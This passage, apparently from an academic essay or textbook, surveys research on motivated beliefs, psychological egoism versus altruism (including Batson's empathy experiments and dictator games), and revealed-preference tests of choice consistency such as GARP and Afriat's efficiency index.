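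Explanations like these are easy to invent. If economists may always assume a hidden price, they can explain any behaviour, and the thesis becomes another version of the truism that everyone maximises something. Stigler and Becker accept that nobody can prove the thesis directly, and they ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. They also point out that prices somewhat limit which explanations fit, because people should do less of something when its price rises. To test the thesis, we therefore have to measure the supposed price separately from the behaviour it is meant to explain.

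Henrich and colleagues could check the effect of one incentive, the risk of refusal. In the nine societies where they had the figures, it did not help to explain why some societies made higher offers than others. In six of the societies studied, people who worked for wages made no higher offers than their neighbours, though they did among the Orma. If market involvement raised offers by changing each person's own incentives and knowledge, we would expect a clearer pattern among individuals. The results fit better with norms that a whole community shares. But people can follow a norm out of self-interest as well as preference, since breaking it may bring trouble from the neighbours, and players may not have trusted the researchers to keep their choices secret.

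A better test would change people's circumstances at random and see whether their preferences change too. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (2014), an experiment named after Stigler and Becker's article, randomly altered the opportunities open to its participants and measured their attitudes to risk, competitiveness and confidence. It found considerable differences between people at any one time. This counts against the claim that tastes are much the same, unless the differences come from something unmeasured in people's pasts.

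Migrants offer another test. Suppose people from two countries settle in the same city and face the same prices and laws. If their grandchildren still behave differently, tastes passed down in families become a more likely explanation. If the differences vanish within a few years, Stigler and Becker look right.

The peace deals are hard to explain on their view, because the same payment made some settlers less hostile and others more hostile. An explanation based on prices alone would have to assume that absolutists lose something by accepting money that the others don't, such as their neighbours' respect. Researchers could test this in a survey by varying whether neighbours would learn a participant's answer. If absolutists were just as angry when no one would find out, fear of what the neighbours would think could not explain their anger.

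So far, the advice to look for differences in circumstances has more support than the claim that tastes hardly differ. But cultural explanations of behaviour must meet the same standard. If our only evidence that the Au value freedom from debt is that they refused large offers, citing that value doesn't explain the refusals.

### Beliefs that serve the believer

The absolutists' anger may have another source. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Identity, Dignity, and Taboos*, suggest that taboos on trading certain things, or even thinking about trading them, protect fragile beliefs that those things are priceless. On this view, a settler refuses to consider the money partly because considering it might weaken a belief he values. This is an example of motivated belief, which a person holds partly because it is pleasant or useful.

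Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, describe two advantages of believing what one would like to be true. Some of these beliefs feel good, such as the belief that one is clever or will stay healthy, and others are useful. A student who exaggerates the rewards of hard work may keep at it when she would otherwise give up, and a salesman who has convinced himself may find it easier to convince his customers. People protect these beliefs by avoiding information, explaining away bad news, or doing things that seem to prove them.

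The drawback is that people act on their comfortable beliefs and later pay for the mistakes. Bénabou (2016), in *The Economics of Motivated Beliefs*, sets this out in a formula. If we leave out the effort of deceiving oneself, the version for pleasant beliefs is

V = −c·e + s·E_b[U] + δ·E_t[U].

V is how well things go for the person overall. She puts an amount e of effort or money into something, at a cost of c per unit. U is what she will eventually get. E_b[U] is what she expects to get, given what she has come to believe, and E_t[U] is what she should expect, given the evidence she actually received. The weight s measures how much she enjoys looking forward to a good outcome, and δ measures how much the outcome itself counts. A rosy belief raises the middle term, but it can lead her to waste effort, which lowers the first term.

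Suppose that a woman owns a restaurant worth £100,000 if her street thrives and £20,000 if it declines. She could refit it for £10,000, which would bring in £30,000 if the street thrives and nothing otherwise. She then receives conclusive evidence that the street will decline. Let s be 0.2 and δ be 1. In thousands of pounds, if she faces the facts and skips the refit, V is

0.2 × 20 + 20 = 24.

If she persuades herself that the street will thrive, she pays for the refit and V is

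−10 + 0.2 × 130 + 20 = 36.

Denial wastes £10,000, but the hope it gives her is worth more than that. Now suppose her restaurant is only a stall, worth £10,000 if the street thrives and £2,000 if not, with everything else unchanged. Facing the facts gives 0.2 × 2 + 2 = 2.4, and denial gives −10 + 0.2 × 40 + 2 = 0, so she does better to accept the bad news. The model therefore predicts that people will be more prone to wishful thinking about things in which they already have a large stake.

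Bénabou describes an experiment in which Guy Mayraz tested whether people's interests shape their beliefs. Mayraz randomly assigned 145 people to be "farmers", who earned more if the price of wheat was high, or "bakers", who earned more if it was low. They all looked at charts of past wheat prices and predicted a later price, with a bonus for accuracy. The farmers tended to predict higher prices than the bakers. Because the roles were random, neither general optimism nor pride in one's own abilities can explain the difference.

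Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Bénabou also describes a study that traced the private home purchases of about 400 people who worked in mortgage securitisation before the financial crisis. They bought more second homes during the boom, were slower to sell than lawyers and stock analysts when prices fell, and lost money as a result. This suggests that they believed in the boom, since they would presumably have kept their own savings out of the market if they had known it was about to collapse. But it does not show why they believed in it. They may have done so because their careers depended on it, or because everyone they worked with said the same thing.

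Bénabou and Tirole propose some ways to distinguish motivated beliefs from ordinary errors. One sign is that most people read mixed feedback in their own favour. If they were only favouring what they already thought, an insecure person would read it as proof of her failings. Ordinary errors should also be rarer among people who reason well. In research by Dan Kahan and colleagues, those who scored highest on tests of numeracy and reflection handled neutral questions better, but on subjects such as gun control they were more likely to explain away unwelcome evidence. Anger is another sign, because someone who only wanted to get things right would have no reason to resent new information. None of these signs is decisive alone. An absolutist settler might be angry about the offer of money because it threatens his belief, or just because he finds it insulting.

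### Huntington's disease

The stakes are much higher for people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disorder that usually appears between 30 and 50 and leads to death about 20 years later. A child of an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting it. A blood test can show for certain who has inherited it, but few people take the test, even though the result would help them make decisions about children, work and retirement.

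In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey used data on 1,001 people at risk in the United States and Canada who had not taken the test when they enrolled. Fewer than 10 per cent took a predictive test over roughly the next ten years. Examiners regularly checked the participants for signs of the disease, without telling them the results, and asked them to estimate their chance of carrying the gene. Among untested people whom an examiner was at least 99 per cent confident had the disease, the average estimate was 52 per cent, and 11 per cent said there was no chance that they carried the gene.

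Their plans were optimistic too. Participants who were sure they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to have retired as similar participants who were sure they did not. Unsure participants, even those whose symptoms implied a risk of at least 90 per cent, retired at the same rate as those who were sure they did not carry it.

Oster and colleagues explain this with a model much like Bénabou's. An untested person can believe that she is healthy and enjoy the years before she falls ill, but she plans badly as a result. A test would improve her plans but take away her hope. If hope matters enough to her, declining even a free test is not a mistake. The model also explains why people at higher risk are more likely to take the test, since the higher their risk, the more they can expect to lose by planning as if they were healthy.

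Parts of the evidence have less flattering explanations. The average answer of 52 per cent is close to the 50 per cent that every participant had known about for years, and some may have repeated that figure without noticing their symptoms or understanding them. Someone who is unsure may also sensibly put off retiring until she has to, because retirement is hard to reverse.

The most serious criticism comes from Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*. The disease damages parts of the brain that people need to notice their own disabilities. Patients underestimate their own difficulties but rate other people's accurately. In one study of people who had already tested positive for the gene, half of those who developed symptoms were unaware of them at first. They could not have been protecting a hope of being free of the gene. Klinowski and Paulsen also point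 out that in the data of Oster and colleagues, the share of people who claimed to have no risk was largest among those with the clearest symptoms. The model predicts that such claims do not become more common as the risk rises.

So the figures for people with obvious symptoms are the most striking but also the weakest evidence for motivated belief. But brain damage can't explain why people without the gene avoid the test, or why people avoid tests for HIV and cancer genes. In these cases, the wish to keep hoping remains a plausible reason.

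### Choosing not to know about harm to others

People may also avoid information that would make it harder to think well of themselves. Kuang, Dana and Weber studied this in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*. One player could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. In another version, the player's payments were the same, but the stranger's were equally likely to be as before or swapped. The player didn't know which, but could find out for free by clicking a button. Players behaved less generously when they could leave the consequences uncertain.

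Someone who cared only about money would take the $6 in both versions, while someone who cared only about a fair result would click the button before choosing. Neither description fits a player who is generous when she knows the consequences but takes the $6 without looking when she doesn't. She seems to want the extra dollar without knowingly taking it at someone else's expense.

*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 comparisons from experiments of this kind, with 6,531 participants. When people could choose whether to see the information, 40 per cent avoided it, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received it. If those who looked chose as they would have if simply given the information, the whole fall came from the 40 per cent who didn't look. Altruistic choices then fell by 15.6 / 0.4 = 39 points in that group,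 so most of its members probably chose as they would have with the information.

Some of those who didn't look may have been inattentive or in a hurry. Vu and colleagues report evidence consistent with people seeking an excuse so they can still think well of themselves. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024) complain in *What's moral wiggle room?* that researchers have treated several different explanations as one. A player might worry about what others will think, expect to feel guilty, or believe that selfishness is more acceptable when the consequences are unclear. In the last case, not knowing the consequences changes what she thinks is right, so she need not be deceiving herself.

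### Which beliefs set the standard

If interest shapes belief, people's own beliefs don't give us a fixed standard for judging what they do. The restaurant owner acted sensibly given the belief she ended up with, because she expected to turn £10,000 into £30,000. Given the evidence she had received, the refit was a waste of money. If we count the pleasure of hoping, as the formula does, she was better off for deceiving herself. Anyone who says she acted for her own benefit as she saw it has to specify whether they mean the belief she held when she paid the builders or the one she would have held if she had given bad news as much weight as good news.

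The formula could also make the self-interest claim empty again. Whenever someone acts on a foolish belief and suffers for it, we can say the comfort of believing it must have outweighed the harm. That explains nothing if the foolish belief is our only evidence of the comfort. Mayraz avoided this problem by deciding who would gain from high prices before asking for any predictions.

LM's beliefs are harder to assess. Bénabou expects wishful thinking to be most common where people have a large stake that they can't easily give up and where the truth will come out late. A belief in everlasting life meets both conditions, and a Witness who stops believing may lose her friends as well as her hope. LM therefore had an interest in keeping her faith, but this doesn't show that she kept it for that reason or that it was false. If she kept it for that reason, refusing blood was still to her benefit,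 judged by the beliefs she held in hospital, but her interests had helped to shape those beliefs.

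## Whether people ultimately want only their own good

Someone who keeps a belief because it suits her may still, it seems, want things other than her own good. Psychological egoists say that people want such things only as a means to their own welfare. The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) quotes the French writer La Rochefoucauld, who called even the most disinterested love "a kind of bargain".

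Egoism is the claim that people ultimately want only their own welfare, so a single ultimate desire for anything else, in one person, would refute it. A desire isn't egoistic just because it is one's own, since the dispute is about what people desire. The desire that refutes egoism needn't be kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the examples of wanting to harm an enemy, to preserve great art and to obey God. Psychological altruism is the claim that people sometimes ultimately want someone else to fare well. Most of the research has tested egoism against this claim, though both could be false.

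### Butler's stone

Bishop Butler argued in 1726 that pleasure can't be the only thing people want. A hungry woman enjoys eating but wouldn't enjoy swallowing a stone, and Butler thought this was because she has an appetite for food and none for stones. If things give us pleasure only when we already want them, then we must want something other than pleasure.

The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson replied in 1998 that this doesn't show which desires are ultimate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their reply as two causal chains. Butler's argument supports the first:

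desire for food → eating → pleasure

But an egoist can accept all of that and add a link at the start:

ultimate desire for pleasure → desire for food → eating → pleasure

On the longer chain, the woman wants food before she enjoys it, but she wants it because she expects to enjoy it. Butler can't simply insist that her desire for food was ultimate, because that is what he had to prove. Sober and Wilson also point out that some pleasures, such as the taste of sugar, don't seem to depend on an earlier desire.

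Their reply also weakens Feinberg's argument about Lincoln. Lincoln's relief may show that he wanted the piglets to be safe, but he may have wanted this only because the thought of them in danger was unpleasant. To find out what he ultimately wanted, we would have to offer him relief without saving the piglets.

### Elaine and the electric shocks

The psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades running experiments of this kind. Batson and Laura Shaw (1991) explain the method with a story about Frank, who wonders whether Suzie is interested in him or only in going to a concert. If she loses interest once she can get to the concert without him, he can conclude that she was only interested in the concert.

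Batson distinguishes two feelings people have when they see someone suffer. Personal distress is feeling upset, anxious or alarmed. Empathy, as he uses the word, is feeling sympathetic, compassionate or tender. He hypothesizes that empathy produces an ultimate desire to end the other person's suffering. The obvious egoistic alternative is that empathy is unpleasant, like distress, and that people help to stop feeling it. But if they only want the feeling to stop, walking away should work as well as helping.

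In an experiment published in 1981, Batson and his colleagues had 44 female students each watch another student, Elaine, over what they thought was closed-circuit television. Elaine was an actor on videotape. She appeared to receive electric shocks at random intervals while trying to do a task, and after the second trial she said that a childhood accident had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The observer then had a chance to take her place.

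Half of the observers could leave if they said no, while the others would have to watch eight more trials. To vary empathy, the researchers gave each observer a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Its answers were either very like the observer's own or very different, because people tend to feel more empathy for those who resemble them. There were 11 observers in each of the four groups:

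| Empathy | Leaving | If people want relief | If empathy produces altruism | Offered to take the shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Easy | Few help | Few help | 2 of 11 |
| Low | Hard | Many help | Many help | 7 of 11 |
| High | Easy | Few help | Many help | 10 of 11 |
| High | Hard | Many help | Many help | 9 of 11 |

The two hypotheses make different predictions only when empathy is high and leaving is easy. In that condition, all but one of the observers offered to help. The groups are small, but if the questionnaires had made no difference to people who could leave, a gap as wide as the one between 2 and 10 helpers would occur by chance only about once in 500 experiments.

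A single experiment could still mislead, since people may respond to someone similar for reasons other than empathy. In-Mind's *Altruism* counts more than half a dozen experiments with the same logic, and Batson's group tested more than one kind of need. In one study they told observers that the shocks would be clearly painful, though harmless. Even observers who reported a good deal of empathy then tended to leave when they could. This is consistent with altruism, because a person can have an ultimate desire to help and a stronger desire to avoid pain. But the result suggests that the desire to help strangers is often fairly weak.

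A more serious problem is that leaving the room may not stop someone from thinking about Elaine. You would hardly expect to forget your mother's great distress by walking out. So perhaps observers with high empathy helped because they saw no other way to get relief. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easy participants thought it would be to put the victim out of their minds. Those who felt empathy helped more even when they expected to forget the victim easily.

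### Blame, sadness, guilt and joy

Helping can bring other rewards, and Batson's group tried to remove these one at a time. To test whether people help because they fear what others will think, they had students read notes from a lonely first-year student called Janet and then invited them to spend time with her. Some believed both Janet and the experimenter would know if they refused. Others answered in sealed envelopes and believed Janet would never learn that anyone had asked. To raise empathy, the researchers asked some students to imagine how Janet felt. These students offered her more time than the rest, whether or not anyone would know.

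The egoists' best result came from research on sadness. If people help because empathy makes them sad and helping cheers them up, they shouldn't help when it can't change their mood. Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested this in 1987 by giving participants a harmless drink or pill and telling some of them that it would keep their mood from changing for a while. High-empathy participants who believed this helped less. In 1989, Batson's group instead told some participants that they were about to have an experience that would cheer them up whether or not they helped. Those with high empathy helped just as much. The two tests may disagree because the drug story distracted people from the victim, but this is only a guess.

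Guilt did not explain the helping either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Batson let some participants believe that few others had volunteered, which should have made it easier to refuse without feeling bad. This did not reduce helping among those who felt empathy. He also tested whether people help in order to feel proud of themselves, in which case they should feel better after helping than after the problem goes away by itself. But the mood of high-empathy participants depended on whether the person still needed help, not on who had provided it.

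In *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991), Batson's group tested whether people help in order to share in the other person's joy. The researchers told some participants that they would hear how the woman they could help was getting on, and others that they would not. Someone who helps for the pleasure of good news has little reason to help if no news is coming. But high-empathy participants did not help less when they expected to hear nothing.

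Cialdini, Brown and colleagues, in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), object to this way of ruling out egoism. An experiment that removes the fear of blame may leave guilt in place, and one that removes guilt may leave sadness. People could therefore act from self-interest in every experiment, but with a different selfish motive each time. This would take a good deal of luck, because the motive at work in each experiment would have to be one that Batson wasn't testing and would have to be stronger in people who feel empathy.

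### Feeling at one with someone

Cialdini and colleagues proposed that when we feel close to someone, we may see part of ourselves in her, so that in helping her we are partly helping ourselves. They asked 90 students to think of a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative, and to imagine that this person had just been evicted. The students chose how much help they would give, from none to a rent-free home, and rated their feelings and their "oneness" with the person. They rated oneness by picking one of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles and saying how far they would use the word "we" to describe the relationship.

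Oneness predicted help much better than empathy did, with a correlation of 0.76 against 0.45. When the researchers analysed both together with distress and sadness, oneness accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in help that nothing else explained, and empathy for less than half of one per cent. They found the same pattern in two more studies, which also covered helping orphaned children and someone who needed to make a phone call.

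These results come from what students said they would do in imaginary situations. The measure of oneness is also very similar to a measure of how close the relationship is, and the researchers had varied closeness directly. Unsurprisingly, people would offer more to a brother than to someone they recognise from class, and they call themselves and the brother "we".

Even if oneness does cause the helping, this probably doesn't support egoism. Someone who saves for her own old age is looking after herself, but nobody who picks two overlapping circles thinks that she *is* her brother. Cialdini and colleagues say that people don't confuse their bodies or circumstances with those of others. If a woman knows that her brother has no home, and wants him to have one because she feels close to him, her desire seems to be for his good. The researchers also appeal to shared genes, but people can have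 a desire because it helped to spread their ancestors' genes without wanting to spread genes, as they do when they want water.

Batson and colleagues replied in *Is Empathy-Induced Helping Due to Self-Other Merging?* (1997). They told participants about a young woman in need who studied either at their own university or at a rival one. Those who imagined her feelings were more willing to help, wherever she studied, and none of three measures of merging could account for this. Neuberg, Cialdini and colleagues answered in *Does Empathy Lead to Anything More Than Superficial Helping?* that Batson had not measured the alternatives properly, and they offered new data in support of oneness. The link between empathy and helping looks solid. McAuliffe and colleagues confirmed it in 2018 in a preregistered online study of 680 people.

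### Giving money away

In a dictator game, one person decides how to divide a sum of money with a stranger, who cannot refuse the division, so the dictator can safely keep everything. In 2011 the economist Christoph Engel combined the results of 616 versions of the game. On average, dictators gave away 28 per cent. About 36 per cent gave nothing, 17 per cent gave half and 5 per cent gave everything.

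So most people don't take all the money they can get, but many of them may be protecting their reputation. In 1994 Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues arranged a game so that even the experimenters couldn't tell who had given what, and about two thirds of the dictators gave nothing. When Todd Cherry and colleagues combined this secrecy with money the dictators had earned in a test, more than nine in ten gave nothing. But Franziska Barmettler and colleagues (2012) changed only whether the experimenter could identify the players, and found no significant effect.

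Jason Dana and colleagues (2006) let dictators with $10 to divide take $9 and leave instead, in which case the stranger would never learn that there had been a game. About a third took the $9. This is odd if they cared only about money, since they could have kept all $10, and also odd if they wanted the stranger to have some, since they could have kept $9 and given away $1. Almost nobody left when the stranger would not have learned about the game even if they stayed. The dictators who took the $9 seem to have been willing to pay a dollar to avoid disappointing someone or looking mean, rather like the players who preferred not to know how their choice affected a stranger.

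This does not necessarily contradict the experiment on Janet, in which secrecy made no difference to the effect of empathy, because Batson never claimed that people help altruistically when they feel no empathy. The dictators knew nothing about the stranger, and nobody had asked them to imagine how the stranger felt.

The economist James Andreoni suggested around 1990 that donors also enjoy the act of giving, and he called this enjoyment a "warm glow". In his model, a donor's utility depends on three things:

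U = U(x, G, g),

where x is what she spends on herself, G is the total that the cause receives from everyone, and g is her own gift. A donor who cares only about x and G is a pure altruist in the economists' sense. One who cares only about x and g is giving for the glow. Most people, Andreoni thought, care about all three.

We can tell these donors apart by how they respond when someone else gives. Suppose a woman has $40, others have already given a child $10, and she adds $20. She keeps $20 and the child gets $30. Now suppose we first take $6 from her and give it to the child, so that she has $34 and the child has $16. A pure altruist will cut her gift by $6, to $14, because that still leaves her with $20 and the child with $30. If she instead gives for the glow, and always gives half of what she has, she will give $17. Economists call the fall in her gift "crowding out", and it is complete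 only for the pure altruist.

Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm, Lise Vesterlund and Huan Xie (2017) noticed that the result of such a test should depend on how much others have given. When others have given little, the child still needs a lot, and a donor with mixed motives will respond mainly to that need. As others give more, the need becomes less pressing, but she gets the same glow from her own gift, so glow should make up more of her motive and crowding out should be less complete. Earlier experiments had tested only one level, so they could easily have missed it.

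In one experiment, each participant received money to share with a real child whose home had suffered a fire. The experiment varied both the participant's budget and the amount the child would receive anyway. That other money crowded out participants' own gifts less completely when the child was already getting more, which indicated some warm glow, or satisfaction from the act of giving itself. But the warm glow was weak, and concern for what the child received explained most of the giving.

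This counts against the view that people give mainly to enjoy giving. It doesn't refute egoism, because a pure altruist in the economists' sense may want the child to have books only because thinking of him reading them makes her happy. Sen would call that sympathy. Her choices would be the same if she wanted him to have the books for his own sake, and they could satisfy GARP either way. Experiments on giving measure what people's choices respond to, and we need experiments like Batson's to find out why they respond that way.

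### What natural selection would favour

Sober and Wilson tried to settle the question by asking which motives parents are likely to have evolved. Children die without care, so natural selection should favour whatever makes parents provide it reliably. A parent who ultimately wants only pleasure and freedom from pain will help a crying child if the crying upsets her enough and she believes that helping is the best way to feel better. A parent who also wants the child to be well for its own sake doesn't need that distress or belief in order to help. Sober and Wilson argue that this second motive was just as available to natural selection, required no more energy and would have been more reliable, so parents probably have it.

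But a motive that depends on fewer steps can still be less reliable. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose a pleasure-seeking parent is upset by her child's crying 95 per cent of the time, is upset enough to act in 95 per cent of those cases, and in 95 per cent of those believes that helping will bring the most relief. She helps about 86 per cent of the time, since 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86. A parent who directly desires her child's welfare would be less reliable if that desire outweighed her other desires only 80 per cent of the time.

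Having both selfish and altruistic motives would be safer than having only one kind, but natural selection doesn't always produce a backup. People have only one liver, for example. Natural selection also often works through feelings, as when we run from danger because we are afraid, and this seems to work well enough. The evolutionary argument therefore makes altruism somewhat more plausible but doesn't show that it exists.

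Studies of small children also suggest that people don't want only their own good. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that children of 18 months will cross a room to pick up a clothes peg that an adult has dropped, even if they have to leave a new toy. Rewarding children for helping seems to make them less keen to help. The children may have learned to help because adults praised them for it earlier, though they are young to be managing their reputations. Related claims about babies have held up less well. In 2025 Kelsey Lucca and colleagues reported a study in which 37 laboratories tried to confirm that babies under a year old prefer a puppet-like character who helps another to one who hinders. Only 49 per cent of the babies chose the helper.

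Even if children learn to care about others because it brings them rewards, a desire that began as a way of getting praise may now be for the other person's good. The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz call such desires altruistic, but "non-classically" so, because of where they came from. The distinction is useful for tracing a desire's history, but an egoist who calls the desire selfish has to show that it would fade once the rewards stopped. So far there is little evidence that it would.

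### Rewards that no experiment removes

The evidence has mostly gone against egoist theories that specify what reward people seek by helping. If people help those they feel for in order to escape an unpleasant sight, avoid blame or hear good news, they should help less when they can get these things without helping, or can't get them at all, but on the whole they don't.

But experimenters can't easily remove some rewards, such as avoiding punishment by God. Many people believe that God sees what sealed envelopes hide from others, and that he punishes those who ignore someone in need. If they also think he punishes them more for ignoring people they feel sorry for, they would behave in Batson's experiments just as altruists would. Doris, Stich and colleagues, in *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* (2025), mention research by Batson on religious people in which one group's helping looked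 altruistic, though other explanations remained possible. Researchers could test this idea further by comparing believers with atheists. If atheists who feel empathy help as readily as believers do when nobody is watching, fear of God can't be the general explanation.

An egoist could instead suppose that people help for an inner reward that they always expect, that comes only from helping, and that nothing else can replace. This fits every result so far because it predicts whatever altruism predicts. But like the hidden prices that economists can invent, the reward explains nothing unless the egoist can say how to detect it separately from the helping.

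Ruling out egoism would not establish altruism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people may ultimately want to follow the norms of their culture, many of which require them to help others, and that researchers have hardly begun to test this. Someone who helped Elaine only because decent people do that sort of thing would be neither an egoist nor an altruist. Some helping may also be habit, with no ultimate desire behind it.

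In 1986 the philosopher Gregory Kavka defended a weaker view called "predominant egoism". He thought people act unselfishly only rarely, and mostly when they sacrifice little and others gain a lot, or when they are helping friends, family or a favourite cause. The soldier who throws himself on a grenade doesn't refute this view, because the view allows exceptions. It also fits the observers who left when the shocks were going to hurt, and the dictators who kept their earnings when nobody could find out. "Rarely" is vague, though, and whether Kavka was right may depend on how often people meet someone whose feelings they stop to imagine.

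## What it takes for choices to be coherent

The dispute over egoism is hard to settle, in large part because nobody can observe an ultimate desire directly. Economists often set motives aside and ask only whether a single ranking of the options could have produced all of a person's choices. To answer that, they need a record of what she bought and the prices at the time. This method, called revealed preference, goes back to a 1938 article by the economist Paul Samuelson.

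### A buyer who contradicts herself

Suppose a woman has £10 a week to spend on tea and coffee. In the first week tea costs £1 a packet and coffee costs £2, and she buys 2 packets of tea and 4 of coffee. In the second week the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 packets of tea and 2 of coffee. She spends £10 each week.

At the first week's prices, the basket she bought in the second week would have cost 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = £8, so she could have bought it and spent another £2 on tea or coffee. If she always likes having more, choosing the first basket instead means she strictly prefers it to the second. But at the second week's prices the first basket would have cost 2 × 2 + 4 × 1 = £8, so by the same reasoning she strictly prefers the second basket to the first, and no ranking can put each basket above the other.

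The generalised axiom of revealed preference, GARP, extends this reasoning to any number of purchases. If she buys basket A when basket B would have cost no more, her purchase directly reveals that A is at least as good as B. A chain of such purchases, from A to B and from B to C, indirectly reveals that A is at least as good as C. GARP requires that if her purchases reveal, directly or indirectly, that A is at least as good as B, she never buys B when A would have cost less. With only two goods, comparing purchases in pairs is enough. With three or more, every pair can be consistent while a longer chain forms a cycle, like the three choices that Mongin used to show that maximisation is refutable.

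The tea buyer's purchases violate GARP, but she may have had a good reason for them, such as coffee-drinking guests staying with her in the first week. Her purchases are inconsistent only if the same preference ranking should apply to both weeks.

### Afriat's theorem

*Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) notes that anyone who maximises utility will obviously satisfy GARP. The economist Sydney Afriat proved the much less obvious converse in 1967. If a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP, some utility function gives each basket she bought at least as high a number as any other basket she could have afforded. The function is also continuous, gives higher numbers to larger baskets, and is concave, which means roughly that extra packets add less and less.

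Afriat's proof turns the question into arithmetic. We give each purchase a utility, U, and a positive number, λ, for how much an extra pound was worth to the buyer that week. The purchases satisfy GARP exactly when we can find numbers such that, for any two weeks i and j,

U_i ≤ U_j + λ_j × (cost of basket i at week j's prices − amount spent in week j).

For the tea buyer, this gives

U₂ ≤ U₁ + λ₁ × (8 − 10) = U₁ − 2λ₁ and

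U₁ ≤ U₂ + λ₂ × (8 − 10) = U₂ − 2λ₂.

Because λ₁ and λ₂ are positive, U₂ has to be lower than U₁ and U₁ lower than U₂, which is impossible.

Now suppose she had bought 4 packets of tea and 3 of coffee in the first week, and 3 of tea and 4 of coffee in the second. Each basket would have cost £11 in the other week, so neither purchase reveals a preference for one over the other. The inequalities hold if both utilities are 10 and both values of λ are 1, and from these numbers we can build a utility function. For t packets of tea and c packets of coffee, let

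u = the smaller of t + 2c and 2t + c.

In the first week she can afford only baskets for which t + 2c is at most 10, so none of them has a utility above 10, and the one she buys has exactly 10. The same is true of the second week, with the prices swapped, so both purchases maximise u. Many other functions fit the same two purchases, so this doesn't mean u describes how she feels about tea and coffee.

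Without the assumption that she likes having more, we could say that she is indifferent between all baskets. Any purchase would then maximise her utility, and none could count against the theory. The assumption is weaker than self-interest, since she might be buying the tea for a neighbour, but it does have to be true of the goods in question.

### How bad is a contradiction?

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so a buyer whose choices violate it by a penny fails just like one who chooses at random. Most researchers measure the size of the failure with the critical cost efficiency index, which Afriat proposed in the early 1970s. They shrink every budget by the same proportion when working out what else the buyer could have afforded. The index is the largest fraction of the original budgets at which the contradictions disappear.

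At 80 per cent, we treat the tea buyer as having had £8 each week. The other basket would have cost £8, so it no longer counts as strictly cheaper than what she chose, and the contradiction is gone. Her index is 0.8. Breaking a cycle at one point is enough, so if the other basket had cost £8 in one week and £9.50 in the other, her index would have been 0.95.

Papers disagree about whether an index of 0.8 means that the buyer wasted a fifth of her money. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) interprets the shortfall from 1 as the share of the budget that a person may be wasting. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) objects that money is wasted only if the buyer could have reached the same level of welfare for less. That welfare can't be her utility, because no utility function fits her choices. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's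 Efficiency Index* (2024) defends the first interpretation by treating the buyer as someone who aims for a certain level of utility but spends more than she needs to reach it.

Under u, both baskets she bought have a utility of 8, and in either week she could have reached 8 by spending £8 on the other basket. If u were her real utility function, she would have wasted £2 out of £10. But we have no reason to think it is, since she didn't maximise it. The index is a reasonable measure of how far a person's purchases are from fitting *some* ranking, but it measures her losses only if she has such a ranking and falls short of it by mistake.

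### Consistency and wealth in the Netherlands

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, used the index to study which people choose more consistently and whether they are better off. They ran an online experiment with 1,182 adults from a panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 choices about how to divide points between a blue account and a red one. One choice might allow 20 points in blue and 41 in red, 55.4 in blue and 17.6 in red, or any other combination on the line through those two. The terms of the trade-off varied from round to round, as prices do. The computer later picked one of the 25 rounds and paid out one of the two accounts, with equal probability, at one euro for every four points.

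The average index was 0.881, but scores varied widely. According to the appendix by Choi and colleagues, 22.8 per cent of participants had no violations and 45.2 per cent scored above 0.95. But a tenth scored below 0.68, close to the average of 0.659 for 25,000 simulated people choosing at random. Younger, richer and better-educated people scored higher on average, though the gaps between groups were small compared with the differences within them. For example, people under 35 averaged 0.92 and those aged 65 or over averaged 0.84.

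Choi and colleagues then compared the consistency score of whoever mainly handled a household's finances with the household's wealth, excluding pensions. Households where that person scored one standard deviation higher (about 0.14 in the whole panel) had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth than others with similar income, education, occupation and family structure. The main estimate, from 517 households, was 18 per cent, with a p-value of 0.017. This implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 33 per cent, so the link is probably real but its size is very uncertain. The link was weaker when they measured consistency by an alternative index.

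Consistent people may simply have other traits that make them rich. Controlling for past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness and expected lifespan hardly changed the estimate, though adding scores on a three-question reasoning test reduced it somewhat. Consistent people were also more likely to own their homes, which Dutch tax law strongly favours, so home ownership may be one way they became richer. But nobody assigned consistency at random, and wealth could lead to consistency if people with savings get more practice at trading one account off against another.

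Consistency alone doesn't make a choice sensible. A participant who puts everything into the blue account every time satisfies GARP perfectly, with an index of 1, because she acts as if she wanted only blue points. But she would take an even chance of 40 points in blue over an even chance of 100 in red, which leaves her worse off if benefit means money. Since the accounts are equally likely to pay, a sensible person should treat them alike. To detect choices like hers, Choi and colleagues added to each person's data a copy of their choices with the two accounts swapped. The average index fell to 0.733.

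### Is consistency a stable trait?

If consistency in the experiment reflects a general ability to make good decisions, people who have it should also shop consistently. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested this with regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. The 1,055 who accepted an invitation made 22 choices in an experiment much like the Dutch one. The researchers calculated a second index from records of each participant's monthly spending on meat and vegetables in 2019 and 2020.

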